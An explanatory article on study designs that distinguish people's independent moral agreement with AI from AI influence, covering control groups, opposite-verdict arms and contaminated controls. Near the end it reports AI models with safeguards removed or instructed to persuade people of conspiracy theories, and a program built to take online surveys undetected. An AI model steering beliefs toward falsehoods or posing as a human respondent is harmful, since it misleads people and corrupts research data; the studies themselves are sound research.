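# Study designs that separate independent moral convergence from AI influence

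## Why agreement with an AI can mean different things

People now bring moral questions to AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write replies from vast amounts of text. The replies often contain a verdict, such as that a promise should be kept. Psychologists and philosophers have begun to study how people respond, and people often end up agreeing with the AI. Independent convergence means that they reached the AI's verdict without any effect from the AI. AI influence means the difference that contact with the AI's verdict or arguments made to their agreement. Researchers cannot distinguish the two with a single poll at the end, so they use survey and experimental designs that can at least partly separate them.

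In these designs, an AI verdict is an AI's moral judgment on a case. The researchers fix and record this verdict. Endorsement is a person's agreement with it, whether they state it in a questionnaire or show it in their behavior.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave British participants an everyday dilemma. Someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a four-sentence argument for keeping the promise, based on trust, reliability and the uncle's gratitude. If most people said a week after reading it that the seller should keep the promise, their verdict would match the AI's, but the match could have come about in at least five ways.

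### How people arrive at the same answer

Some readers would have given the same answer without the AI. They thought about the uncle, or remembered a relative who once let them down, and the AI's four sentences made no difference. Some evidence suggests that this group is large. In a later experiment with a similar dilemma, Landes and colleagues asked people for an answer before showing them any advice, on a scale from −50 (take the better offer) to 50 (honour the agreement). In two of the three groups, the average first answer was about 25, which means people already leaned towards keeping the promise.

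Other readers change their minds because the AI's reasons persuade them. For example, someone who has considered only the extra $100 reads that a broken promise damages trust and recognizes that as a strong reason to keep the promise.

People can also agree with an AI out of deference, adopting a verdict because the AI gave it and not because of the reasons on offer. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and uses it to argue that deference depends on what sustains a belief. A person defers if their belief rests on the fact that somebody else holds it, but not if the advice prompted them to see the reason behind it and that reason now sustains the belief. Two readers of the laptop advice can therefore give identical answers and differ only in whether they would still have a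 reason for their answer if they stopped trusting the AI. Many people will fall somewhere in between, since a reader can find an argument fairly good and also be reassured that the AI made it.

With mirroring, the influence runs from people to the AI, which gives its verdict because that verdict matches what the user or the public already thinks. For example, human writing contains many sentences praising people who keep their word, so a reader who agrees with a model trained on it that promises should be kept may only be agreeing with common opinion. Such a reader may also be less critical. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a paper on how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

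Finally, a participant may guess what the researchers hope to see and move the slider to match, without changing their mind. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

All of these look the same in the data. Experiments that try to separate reasons from deference have so far given conflicting results. Landes and colleagues found that good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation alone, while *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that people went along with a supposed AI more when it explained itself.

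### When there is no answer key

For many uses of AI, it matters little which of these routes led someone to agree with it. If a program reads X-rays, doctors can compare its diagnoses with biopsies, whatever a particular radiologist's reasons for agreeing. Moral advice has no equivalent test, and as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer.

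Howell describes a difficulty with trusting a moral adviser that arises even if moral questions have correct answers. We would like to see the adviser's track record, but to establish that it was right in the past, we must already be able to tell right from wrong in those cases. It seems, then, that either we can't establish the record or we didn't need the adviser. Howell sees a partial way out. A person who judges one range of questions well could check the adviser there, then rely on it for questions outside that range. This is a reasonable reply, and it could apply to an AI too, but only if the person's judgments in the first range were their own. If the AI had already shaped them, the person would be checking the AI's answers against views they got from the AI.

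The same circularity threatens any attempt to use public agreement as a substitute for the answer key. Write H for the claim that people who think a case over for themselves would come to accept the AI's verdict, and E for the observation that people who have read the AI's argument accept it. E supports H only to the extent that E is likelier when H is true than when H is false. In other words, this ratio has to be greater than 1:

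P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A persuasive AI raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that people would agree with the AI if H were false. If the AI could persuade people regardless of what they would have concluded alone, the ratio would be 1, and their agreement would not be evidence for or against H.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that ChatGPT at the time gave inconsistent moral advice, and that this advice shifted people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. A poll of people who had read advice favoring one side would have found extra support for that side. Three years later, Landes and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday dilemmas. People who read advice for the selfish option and people who read advice for the generous one ended up roughly 13 points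 apart on a 100-point scale.

### Two answers for each person

Researchers would like to know what each reader would have thought without the AI. In statistical notation, Y(0) is a person's later endorsement of the verdict if they have no contact with the AI, and Y(1) is their later endorsement if they do. Each is 1 if the person endorses the verdict and 0 if not. Every person has both potential outcomes, but only one occurs, so researchers cannot observe Y(0) for someone who has read the AI's argument.

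Krügel and his co-authors tried to measure Y(0) in their 2023 experiment by asking participants what they would have judged without the AI's advice. In an interview with the University of Southern Denmark, they explained that the answers still differed depending on which advice the person had received, so people's guesses at their own Y(0) already carried some of the AI's influence. Yet 80% of participants said that the statements they read had not influenced their answers, according to Scimex's news summary of the experiment, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* Most participants in the 2026 experiments also told Landes and colleagues that the AI had not affected their answer, but the average answers still shifted.

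Researchers can't observe the same person's answer both with and without the AI, so they compare averages across groups. They recruit a sample and randomly assign each person to a group, called an arm of the study. In the simplest version, one arm reads the AI's argument before answering a question, and the other, the control group, answers the same question without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to consult an AI may differ from people who don't; perhaps they were less sure of their opinions. It makes the arms similar on average in age, temperament, earlier opinions and even traits nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then use the control group's answers to estimate how the other arm would have answered, on average, without the AI.

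The Russian experiment by Venerina and colleagues had participants work through moral dilemmas in one of four arms: alone, after hearing a unanimous group of people, after hearing what they believed was an AI's answer, or after hearing that answer with reasons. Those who worked alone were the baseline. The first laptop experiment had no arm without advice, so it can show that opposing advice led to different answers, but not how people would have answered without any advice.

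Researchers can also preregister a study, which means publishing their hypotheses, predictions and planned analyses before collecting data, so that they cannot later present a chance pattern as something they predicted. Landes and colleagues preregistered their second and third experiments but not their first. In the third, absurd reasons pushed participants away from the AI's recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this, so they ask readers to treat it with caution.

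With E[ ] standing for the average over everybody in the population, the two quantities from the opening now have exact definitions:

Independent convergence = E[Y(0)]

AI influence = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The method is possible because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages, which means nobody has to observe both values for the same person.

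### An invented example

Suppose 40% of the people in a study endorse some verdict at the start. Researchers randomly assign them to two groups. One group thinks the question over without any AI, and 55% of them end up endorsing the verdict. The other group reads an AI's argument for the verdict, and 70% end up endorsing it. Independent convergence is 55%, and AI influence is the difference between the groups, 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. Reflection without AI accounts for another 15 points, the rise from 40% to 55%.

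The control group shows that the AI caused part of the rise from 40% to 70% and that part would have happened without it. With only the AI arm, a reader could wrongly attribute all 30 points to the AI's influence. A defender of the AI could instead conclude that, because most people ended up agreeing with it, the AI must have foreseen where their views were heading.

The 55% includes people who held the view throughout, so the 15 points are the relevant figure for changes of mind. The sum 15 + 15 = 30 doesn't imply that people in the AI arm reflected first and were then pushed further. Some may have read the AI's argument instead of thinking, and reached the same view they would have reached by thinking it through themselves.

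Real samples also add noise. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error around the invented 15-point difference would be about 13 points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about 4.

A less obvious limit is that these figures show only the AI's net effect, however large the sample. An argument can win some people over and put others off. The 15-point gain could mean that the AI won over 15% of people and put off no one, so that 55% would endorse the verdict regardless. But it could also mean that the AI won over 25% and put off 10% who would otherwise have endorsed the verdict, so that only 45% would endorse it regardless.

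The possibilities are easy to work out. Let *a* be the percentage of people who would endorse the verdict either way, *b* the percentage who would endorse it only after contact with the AI, *c* the percentage who would endorse it only without the AI, and *d* the percentage who would never endorse it. The control arm gives a + c = 55, the AI arm gives a + b = 70, and the four add up to 100. It follows that

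a = 55 − c,  b = 15 + c,  d = 30 − c

Since *d* cannot be less than zero, *c* can be anything from 0 to 30. So the share who would endorse either way lies between 25% and 55%, and it equals 55% only if the AI turns nobody against the verdict. Three of the possible populations, all of which would produce exactly the same invented results, look like this:

| Turned against the verdict by the AI (*c*) | Endorse either way (*a*) | Won over by the AI (*b*) | Endorse neither way (*d*) | Answer depends on the AI (*b* + *c*) |
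|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 25% | 45% | 0% | 75% |

The bottom row is an extreme case, and few real arguments are likely to be that divisive. Still, somewhere between 36% and 79% of the people in the AI arm who endorse the verdict would have done so without the AI. The group averages cannot narrow that range or show which people would have endorsed the verdict anyway. A researcher who claims that the AI repelled nobody has to defend that claim on other grounds.

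### Does a good argument spoil independence?

So far the calculation has treated everything that comes from the AI as influence, and some people will object to that. Suppose a woman reads the AI's argument for keeping the promise, tests it against her own examples, finds no flaw and changes her mind. She has done what people are supposed to do with arguments, so it seems unfair to group her with someone who just copied the answer.

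On a strict standard, people who changed their minds because of the AI's argument do not count towards independent convergence, since only people who never encountered the argument can show what people conclude independently. A looser standard includes them, because accepting an argument on its merits is not deference. In the invented example, the strict figure is 55%. The looser figure could be as high as 70% if people were persuaded only by the AI's reasons and not by its say-so.

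Philosophers were debating a similar question well before chatbots. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raised a problem for moral realists, who hold that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. As *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* summarises it, people routinely defer to experts in many areas of inquiry, but deferring to them on moral questions looks suspicious, which is odd if morality is relevantly like those other areas. That paper's own explanation is that moral deference looks like deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself.

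Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, makes the distinction that the looser standard needs. She objects to relying on what she calls pure moral testimony, a verdict given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", but not to taking moral advice that one critically assesses. When this goes well, the person gains moral understanding, a grasp of why the verdict is true. On her account, someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give it in their own words, infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same for a case that is similar but not identical. For example, a reader who understood the laptop advice should be able to say something sensible about a bicycle promised to a neighbour.

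In a later article, *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) also distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that leaves the learner with first-hand knowledge. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. Howell's point about what sustains a belief also applies here, since the woman above would keep her view if she learned that the AI was a hoax.

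Moral understanding is hard to measure. Howell describes Sam, an ethicist who has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one opposing it. Sam can explain and defend either theory's verdict on almost any case. Unable to choose between them, he asks the moral app which theory is true and accepts its answer. He would pass every test of understanding that Hills lists, even though he deferred to the app on the question that decided his view. A participant who can fluently restate the AI's reasons, and even extend them to the neighbour's bicycle, might be in the same position. For both Hills and Howell, understanding also requires the verdict to be true, so researchers who don't know which verdicts are true can't confirm that a participant understands, even if they can test for the relevant abilities.

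Reasons and trust are also harder to separate than the looser standard implies. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons themselves, and that deliberating well with other people can require limited deference. A reader may accept the AI's claim that a broken promise would hurt the uncle badly, and then reason from it without error. It is unclear how much of her conclusion is then her own.

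Deferring to someone else's moral judgment can still be reasonable. Hills recounts the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. On Jones's account, he should sometimes take women's word that something is sexist. Howell thinks that young children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all. But a person can be right to accept a verdict without their acceptance being evidence for it. Thirty students may be sensible to take an astronomer's word for the distance to a star, but their agreement still rests on a single measurement.

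The strict standard has the better case for checking an AI. Even a reader who weighs every argument fairly can weigh only the arguments she has seen, and here the AI supplied them. The strict figure can also be estimated from random assignment alone, without evidence about how anyone reasoned. Its drawback is that it leaves out some people whose agreement is carefully considered, though fewer than it might seem, because a person in the control group who thinks of the same argument alone, or hears it from a friend who never consulted an AI, counts in full. The looser standard is the right one for asking whether people who use AI advice still hold views of their own, but it needs separate evidence about why they changed their minds.

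Whichever standard researchers adopt, they measure whether people endorse a verdict, not whether it is correct. Howell's character Alastair illustrates the difference. He is a well-trained ethicist with strong intuitions who consulted no app and can defend his verdicts against any objector, but he is wrong because of one subtle mistake in his reasoning. A whole population could likewise reason independently and with great care, and still converge on an error. Constructivists hold that a moral verdict is right because people would accept it under suitable conditions of reflection, so they will see a closer link between convergence and truth. But those conditions are usually far more demanding than a week's thought and a questionnaire. If 55% of a sample said that the seller owes the uncle his laptop, even a constructivist would need a further argument to conclude that this is true.

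## Letting the AI argue for opposite verdicts

A control group shows how far an AI's argument moved people, but not whether the AI could have moved them just as far the other way. To test this, researchers also have the same AI argue for the opposite verdict.

Researchers start with a question that has two contrary answers, such as whether a seller must keep a promise to an uncle or may break it. They write matching instructions for arguing each side and check that the AI follows them. Then they randomly assign each participant to one of three arms: an AI that argues for one verdict, an AI that argues for the other (the opposite-verdict arm), or no AI. Everyone answers the same question at the end. Afterwards, the researchers should tell people in both AI arms that the AI was instructed to argue its side.

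In the invented example, the AI's case for the verdict raised endorsement by 15 points, from 55% to 70%. Suppose the AI's case against the verdict lowers endorsement by 20 points, from 55% to 35%. The two AI arms are then 35 points apart.

If the question is yes or no, the 35% also means that 65% of people in the opposite-verdict arm sided with the AI. People therefore agree with the AI 70% of the time when it defends the answer most people reach unaided, and 65% of the time when it defends the answer most people reject. The likelihood ratio is 70/65, or about 1.08, so one person's agreement is almost no evidence of what people would conclude by themselves.

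The gap also sets a minimum for how many people the AI can steer. Of every 100 people, 70 endorse the verdict after hearing the case for it, and at most 35 of those 70 would still endorse it after hearing the case against it. So at least 35% of people would give whichever answer the AI argued for. The share could be as high as 65% if the AI also pushes some people toward the verdict it argues against.

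### ChatGPT on both sides of the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Without being told which side to take, ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of the six before the participant judged one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path.

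People's judgments followed the advice in both directions and in both dilemmas. Most people ordinarily refuse to push the stranger off the bridge, but advice to do so reversed the majority's answer, at least when the researchers credited it to a "moral advisor". Participants also thought other people were easier to sway than they were themselves. While 80% believed they would have made the same judgment without the advice, only 67% believed this of the others, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

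The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans but, as they had preregistered, analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. If people who disagreed with the advice were worse at remembering it, excluding them would make the advice look more influential than it was. Like the first laptop experiment, this one had no arm without advice.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to supply the missing no-advice comparison, using Japanese participants and advice from GPT-4. Without advice, 50.5% thought it right to pull the switch and 22.5% thought it right to push the stranger. Advice moved answers on the switch in both directions but made no detectable difference on the bridge. Ikeda credits the control group with revealing the bridge result. However, comparing the groups that read opposite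 advice about the bridge requires no control group, and their answers differed in the American experiment but not in the Japanese one. The two experiments' results conflict, perhaps because of culture or wording. Ikeda's control group was also not randomly assigned, because it consisted of 111 people who had answered a separate survey a few weeks earlier.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

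Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, replaced the single screenshot with long conversations. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that morality means following certain rules, such as not harming people. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. The researchers preregistered both experiments in October 2024.

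In Study 1, participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and then gave their own judgment. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people recruited.

The researchers needed a score that shows more than how often someone accepts harm for a greater good. If that count falls after a conversation with the deontological chatbot, the person may care more about the rule against harm, or less about the outcome. Process dissociation measures the two separately by using two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) illustrates the method with a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and child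 only by swerving. In the incongruent version, swerving would hit an old woman, so it breaks the rule against harm but leads to the better outcome. In the congruent version, swerving would hit a group of children, so it breaks the rule and leads to the worse outcome.

The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. If they don't, they reject the harmful act because it is harmful with probability D. Otherwise they accept it. This gives

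P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting one from the other gives U, and then D follows:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

An invented participant rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 4 of 10 incongruent ones, so U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A second invented participant rejects it in 6 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 4 of 10 incongruent ones. Both accept harm for the greater good equally often, but the second has weaker inclinations of both kinds, with U = 0.2 and D = 0.5.

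The scores that Lyu and colleagues report for Study 1 are centred near zero:

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

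Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for by almost the same amount, 0.83 for the deontological one and 0.84 for the utilitarian one. Someone who saw only the utilitarian arm might have concluded that discussing dilemmas carefully leads people towards utilitarianism.

After the conversations, the two arms differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These lasting differences make it unlikely that people were only being agreeable in the moment, though they don't show why people still held the view. Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the deontological shift faded while the utilitarian one stayed stable is weakly supported. The scores fell by 0.23 and 0.16 respectively, and although only the larger fall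 was statistically significant, that doesn't mean the two falls differed.

Study 1 had no arm without AI. Participants' first answers only partly substitute for one, because people may answer differently simply from seeing the dilemmas a second time. Repetition should affect both arms alike, though, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

### Adding a control group and real policies

Study 2 did have a control group without AI. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or the same dilemmas alone, and analysed data from 274 of them. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and about the same on deontological inclination. People who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lower on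 utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75), so this chatbot seems to have influenced people's inclinations more.

The scoring method could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the invented participant with U = 0.5 and D = 0.8 copies the chatbot's verdict on half the dilemmas and otherwise answers as before. If the utilitarian chatbot recommends whatever its principle implies, copying it raises U to 0.75 and leaves D at 0.8. The deontological chatbot would recommend rejecting the harm every time, and copying it raises D to 0.93 and cuts U to 0.25. The utilitarian chatbot therefore changes only U, while the deontological chatbot changes both scores, even though the participant copies them equally often. Participants in Study 2 judged each dilemma right after discussing it, so the results could reflect either copying or a change in moral outlook.

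The method also fails for participants who follow the utilitarian chatbot most closely. If someone always chooses the better outcome, U = 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people across the two studies for this reason, too few to matter much.

After the dilemmas, participants were asked to imagine that their local government was considering 11 policies, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. They rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. Neither chatbot was meant to argue about policy. Lyu and colleagues then estimated indirect effects, meaning the part of a chatbot's effect on a rating that runs through the change in participants' deontological or utilitarian inclination. By strengthening deontological inclination, the deontological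 chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest estimated reduction was about half a point, for abortion freedom, and many were closer to a quarter of a point. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy through utilitarian inclination.

These estimates are less reliable than the effects on the inclinations themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not how deontological each person became. People with high deontological scores may dislike the policies for other reasons, such as religion or a cautious temperament, and the estimates could partly reflect those reasons.

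It is also odd that one moral outlook should count against both gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues predicted this because they expected deontological thinking to make people wary of actively endorsing a change that might be wrong. But they described every policy as new, so people may simply have become more reluctant to change anything. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out a similar ambiguity in standard dilemmas, where following the moral rule usually means doing nothing. Their alternative, the CNI model, adds dilemmas in which a moral rule calls for action, such as bringing home a doctor with a deadly, contagious virus for treatment, and separately scores sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. A simpler check on the policy results would be to describe the same measures to half the participants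 as existing laws and ask whether to repeal them.

### When one side moves people further

In the invented example, the AI moved people 20 points away from the verdict and only 15 towards it. This could count against the verdict if people can tell strong reasons from weak ones and the better verdict has stronger reasons behind it. An AI that argues equally well for both sides should then win more people over to the better verdict.

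The difference may just be chance. It works out as

(70 − 55) − (55 − 35) = 70 + 35 − 2 × 55 = −5

The comparison counts the control group's figure twice, which doubles that figure's sampling error. With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. Researchers would need roughly 2,200 people in each arm to reduce it to 5 points.

The AI also had more room to lower endorsement than to raise it. Without the AI, 55 of every 100 people would have endorsed the verdict and 45 would have rejected it. The AI raised endorsement by 15 out of a possible 45 points (33%) and lowered it by 20 out of a possible 55 (36%), so most of the apparent difference disappears. Ikeda also asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice to choose the man raised his share, while advice to choose the woman did little. Without advice,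 78% had chosen the woman, so few people were left to persuade. Ikeda suggests instead that stereotypes are hard to argue against.

Even when a question has a correct answer, an AI can seem much more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, could steer people towards right or wrong answers on a quiz. People chose the answer it recommended 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. If, hypothetically, 70% would have answered correctly alone, Claude would have added 19 percentage points to the right answers and 16 to the wrong ones, a gap of 3 points rather than 43.

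Researchers also have to choose at random which side the AI argues for. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead chose the side based on each person's first rating of how immoral an act was, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among people who experienced both, ratings rose by 1.25 points after arguments for strictness and fell by 0.39 after arguments for leniency. However, the chatbot was arguing about different acts in each direction. The low ratings were also further from the overall average, and unusual ratings tend to drift back towards the average when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that such drift does not explain the shifts they found, but the difference in size between the shifts is still little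 evidence about which standard has the better case.

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test of whether the better-supported side persuades more, because fact-checkers can identify that side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.1 after arguments against it. The difference in size between these shifts could easily be due to chance. Average belief started at 55, so the two sides had similar room to change it. Arguing against the theory, usually the true side, did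 produce more large shifts. Among people who heard that case, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for their theory.

In a later experiment, whether arguments for or against the theories moved people further depended on which AI made them. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 17 when arguing against them, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25. If researchers treated the more persuasive side as correct, the same kind of theory would look true when Claude argued and false when Gemini did. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions to promote the theories and argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A researcher who never read those conversations could wrongly conclude that the case for the theories was hopeless. A moral experiment could have the same problem if an AI's training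 makes it reluctant to defend one of the verdicts.

The truth had a clearer advantage when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o was assigned to argue for a theory and fell by 11 when it was assigned to argue against one. Part of this gap came from conversations in which GPT-4o ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote, but a smaller gap remained when it followed instructions. So if both sides have to be honest, a difference in how far they shift people's beliefs can be some evidence of which side is right. In a moral argument, however, fact-checkers can check that the laptop would sell for $300 online, but not whether keeping faith with the uncle matters more than the extra $100.

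One side of a moral question may also have an argument that is easier to understand, or a conclusion that people would like to be true. When egoistic advice shifts people further than altruistic advice, it is most likely because they wanted to keep the money. Researchers can try to make the arguments equally persuasive, as Ikeda did by having eight students rate the advice and choosing texts they rated about equally. But if the better verdict has better reasons behind it, matching the arguments for strength removes the difference the researchers hoped to detect. If they leave the arguments unmatched, they cannot tell whether one side persuaded more people because its reasons were better or because its case was simpler or more welcome.

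## Control groups that never see the AI's view

Most of the figures in the invented example depend on the control group's 55%, the share of people who endorse the verdict after thinking it over without AI. Random assignment keeps the study's AI argument away from those people, but they can still put the question to ChatGPT halfway through the survey, or may have done so last month. If AI influences people whom the researchers count as unexposed, the control group is contaminated, and the 55% no longer describes what people conclude by themselves.

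A control participant can therefore meet an AI's view in the study's own materials, in an AI tool opened while answering, or in daily life before the study began. Researchers have several kinds of control to choose from, and most leave at least one of these routes open:

| Control | Keeps out the study's AI material? | Keeps out AI used while answering? | Keeps out earlier AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
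| Arm with no AI contact | Yes | No | No |
| Arm that chats with the AI about something else | Yes | No | No |
| Arm that reads a human-written text | Yes | No | No |
| Supervised in-person session | Only with one of the arms above | Yes | No |
| People who rarely use AI | Only with one of the arms above | Mostly | Partly |
| Surveys from before late 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions too new for an AI view to have spread | Only with one of the arms above | No | Mostly |

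### How contamination distorts the results

Let c be the share of the control group that has met the AI's case for the verdict. Suppose these people respond to it as the AI arm did, so that 70% of them endorse the verdict, while the rest stay at 55%. The researchers then observe

observed control = (1 − c) × 55% + c × 70%

With c = 0.3, this is 38.5% + 21% = 59.5%. The researchers report independent convergence of 59.5% when the true figure is 55%, and AI influence of 10.5 points when the true figure is 15. The two errors are the same size, because whatever contamination adds to the control group's figure it takes away from the gap between the arms:

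observed influence = 70 − (55 + 15c) = (1 − c) × 15

Researchers who know c can reverse the calculation:

independent convergence = (observed control − c × 70%) / (1 − c)

Here that gives (59.5 − 21) / 0.7 = 55. But researchers rarely know c. A guess of 0.2 would give 56.9%, and a guess of 0.4 would give 52.5%.

The direction of the error depends on what the AI told people. If the same 30% had consulted an AI that argued against the verdict, as persuasively as in the opposite-verdict arm, the control group's figure would be 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 35 = 49%, and the AI's apparent influence would be 21 points. The 35-point gap between the two AI arms doesn't involve the control group, so it is safer to use when researchers distrust their controls. Earlier contact with AI could still shrink that gap if people have already made up their minds.

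Some participants may copy a chatbot's answer instead of thinking. Suppose 30% of people in every arm do this, and their chatbot always endorses the verdict. The control group then shows 0.7 × 55 + 30 = 68.5%, and the AI arm shows 0.7 × 70 + 30 = 79%. The difference is again 10.5 points, but the estimate of independent convergence rises from 55% to 68.5%. Copying therefore distorts the estimate of convergence much more than the estimate of influence.

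### What the control group does instead

The simplest control group answers the question alone. But people in the AI arm also spend several extra minutes on the dilemma, so some of the difference between the arms may come from the extra attention.

A neutral-chat arm controls for the experience of using a chatbot. Its members talk to the same AI for the same length of time as the AI arm, but about something unrelated, such as planning a garden. They still spend less time on the dilemma than the AI arm does. Researchers also have to read the conversations, because a chat about gardens can turn to what people owe their neighbours.

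Researchers can instead give the control group something written by a person. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants were randomly assigned to read either summaries taken from Wikipedia or factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written with its default framing, a liberal one or a conservative one. They then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

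The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the default GPT-4o summaries, a small but statistically significant difference (d = 0.14). It was 3.67 with the liberal framing and 3.36 with the conservative one. Nobody had asked for a slant in the default summaries, so an AI-written "background" text can carry AI influence into a control arm even if it seems neutral.

All four groups read a text, though, so the Wikipedia group doesn't show what people would have thought without reading anything. The default summaries moved people more than 0.1 points from their unaided views if the Wikipedia entries themselves pushed readers in a liberal direction, and less if the entries pushed them the other way.

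The same limit applies to a moral study whose control group reads a human-written argument for the verdict. Suppose 68% of that group endorsed it. Endorsement in the AI group would be only 2 points higher, but it would still be 15 points higher than in a group that read no argument. A comparison with human-written arguments can show whether AI arguments are unusually persuasive. To estimate independent convergence, researchers need a control group that reads either a text that takes no side or no text.

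### How many participants answer with AI

People in any of these arms can still open a chatbot in another window. The political scientist Sean Westwood called language models "a severe, potentially existential threat" to online surveys, in an abstract reproduced by the DC Sociological Society in *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He had built a program that took surveys by itself, and he argued that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

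Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, and his colleagues responded by looking for such programs. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), they found text that a human probably hadn't written in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. On a 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Most of the flagged responses were poor, which suggested that they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI chatbots, since the chatbots the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure. Westwood declined an invitation to join the study. He pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't check its detection tool.

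Both could be right, because Westwood showed what a program can do and Gordon counted how often it happens. Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued in 2026 that contamination is already substantial, but David Rothschild and colleagues have questioned their evidence. Researchers running moral experiments also have to worry about real people who ask a chatbot for help with a question or two.

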